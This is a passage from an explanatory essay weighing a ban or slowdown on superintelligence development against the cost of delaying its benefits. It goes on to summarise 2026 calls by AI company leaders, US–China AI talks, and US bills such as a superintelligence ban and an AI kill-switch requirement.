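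Even a successful ban might only postpone the choice of who controls a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues' possible conditions for lifting a ban include years of success in alignment research and a globally monitored project to develop AI. Governments would still have to decide who runs that project, though the ban would have given them more time. The ban might also collapse before they decided. If leaders came to suspect that a secret project was close to success, they would have to choose between trusting the ban and abandoning it to build a superintelligence themselves.

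### The cost of waiting

A ban would also delay whatever good a superintelligence could do. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He thinks people could still get most of what they want from AI tools that lack the dangerous combination of properties. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth even if nobody trained anything larger.

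A ban could delay benefits large enough to matter even to people who fear extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If a well-controlled superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. If building it now carried a 10 per cent risk of killing all 8 billion people, a ban that removed this risk would save 800 million lives on average, about the number lost in 27 years of delay. If narrower AI tools could prevent half of those 30 million deaths a year, it would take about 53 years of delay to lose as many lives.

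Scher and colleagues attribute the 10 per cent risk estimate to many experts, but the share of deaths that a superintelligence could prevent is invented. The calculation also leaves out future generations. They would lose everything if humanity died out but comparatively little from a delay, so anyone who gives them much weight would accept a far longer ban.

Scher and colleagues want to be ready to wait decades, because nobody knows how long alignment research will take. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Aguirre argues that if a superintelligence turns out to have large benefits that nothing else can provide, people can still build it later, whereas they may be unable to recover from building it too early. This is true of humanity as a whole, but somebody with a fatal illness might die before those benefits arrive.

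### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, a much milder step than a ban. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as summarised in ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access" (Giella, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, 2026). Such evaluators might notice a dangerous project early, but they could not stop a competitor that had kept them out.

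When President Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House that month, they agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would also begin a formal dialogue by November.

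On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He did not mention limits on training. The talks might still build some of the confidence needed for cooperation in a trust dilemma, and Scher and colleagues would begin their plan with transparency and confidence-building measures.

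Wang's warning followed on 22 November, after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed that Claude had helped him prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Nobody had yet verified the proof. In a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He also called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely.

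*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang wrote with two others, dismissed a voluntary moratorium because it would have neither checks nor the threat of force behind it. His post did not call for a ban, so he has not clearly changed his mind. He did say that the whole industry would probably have to depart from its "default path", and he pointed to Mark Zuckerberg's request that every laboratory use most of its computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company was doing this, because both uses involve running existing models on chips.

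In an August essay that Giella quotes, Zuckerberg objected to the view that only "an extreme concentration of power" could make such a dangerous technology safe. He was defending wide access, but his objection also applies to a ban with only two enforcers.

Some American politicians want to go further than the companies. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang's post by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and she supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down in an emergency. An American ban would restrain several of the leading developers, but if no other country followed, Scher and colleagues' estimate implies that it would delay frontier AI development by only about six months.
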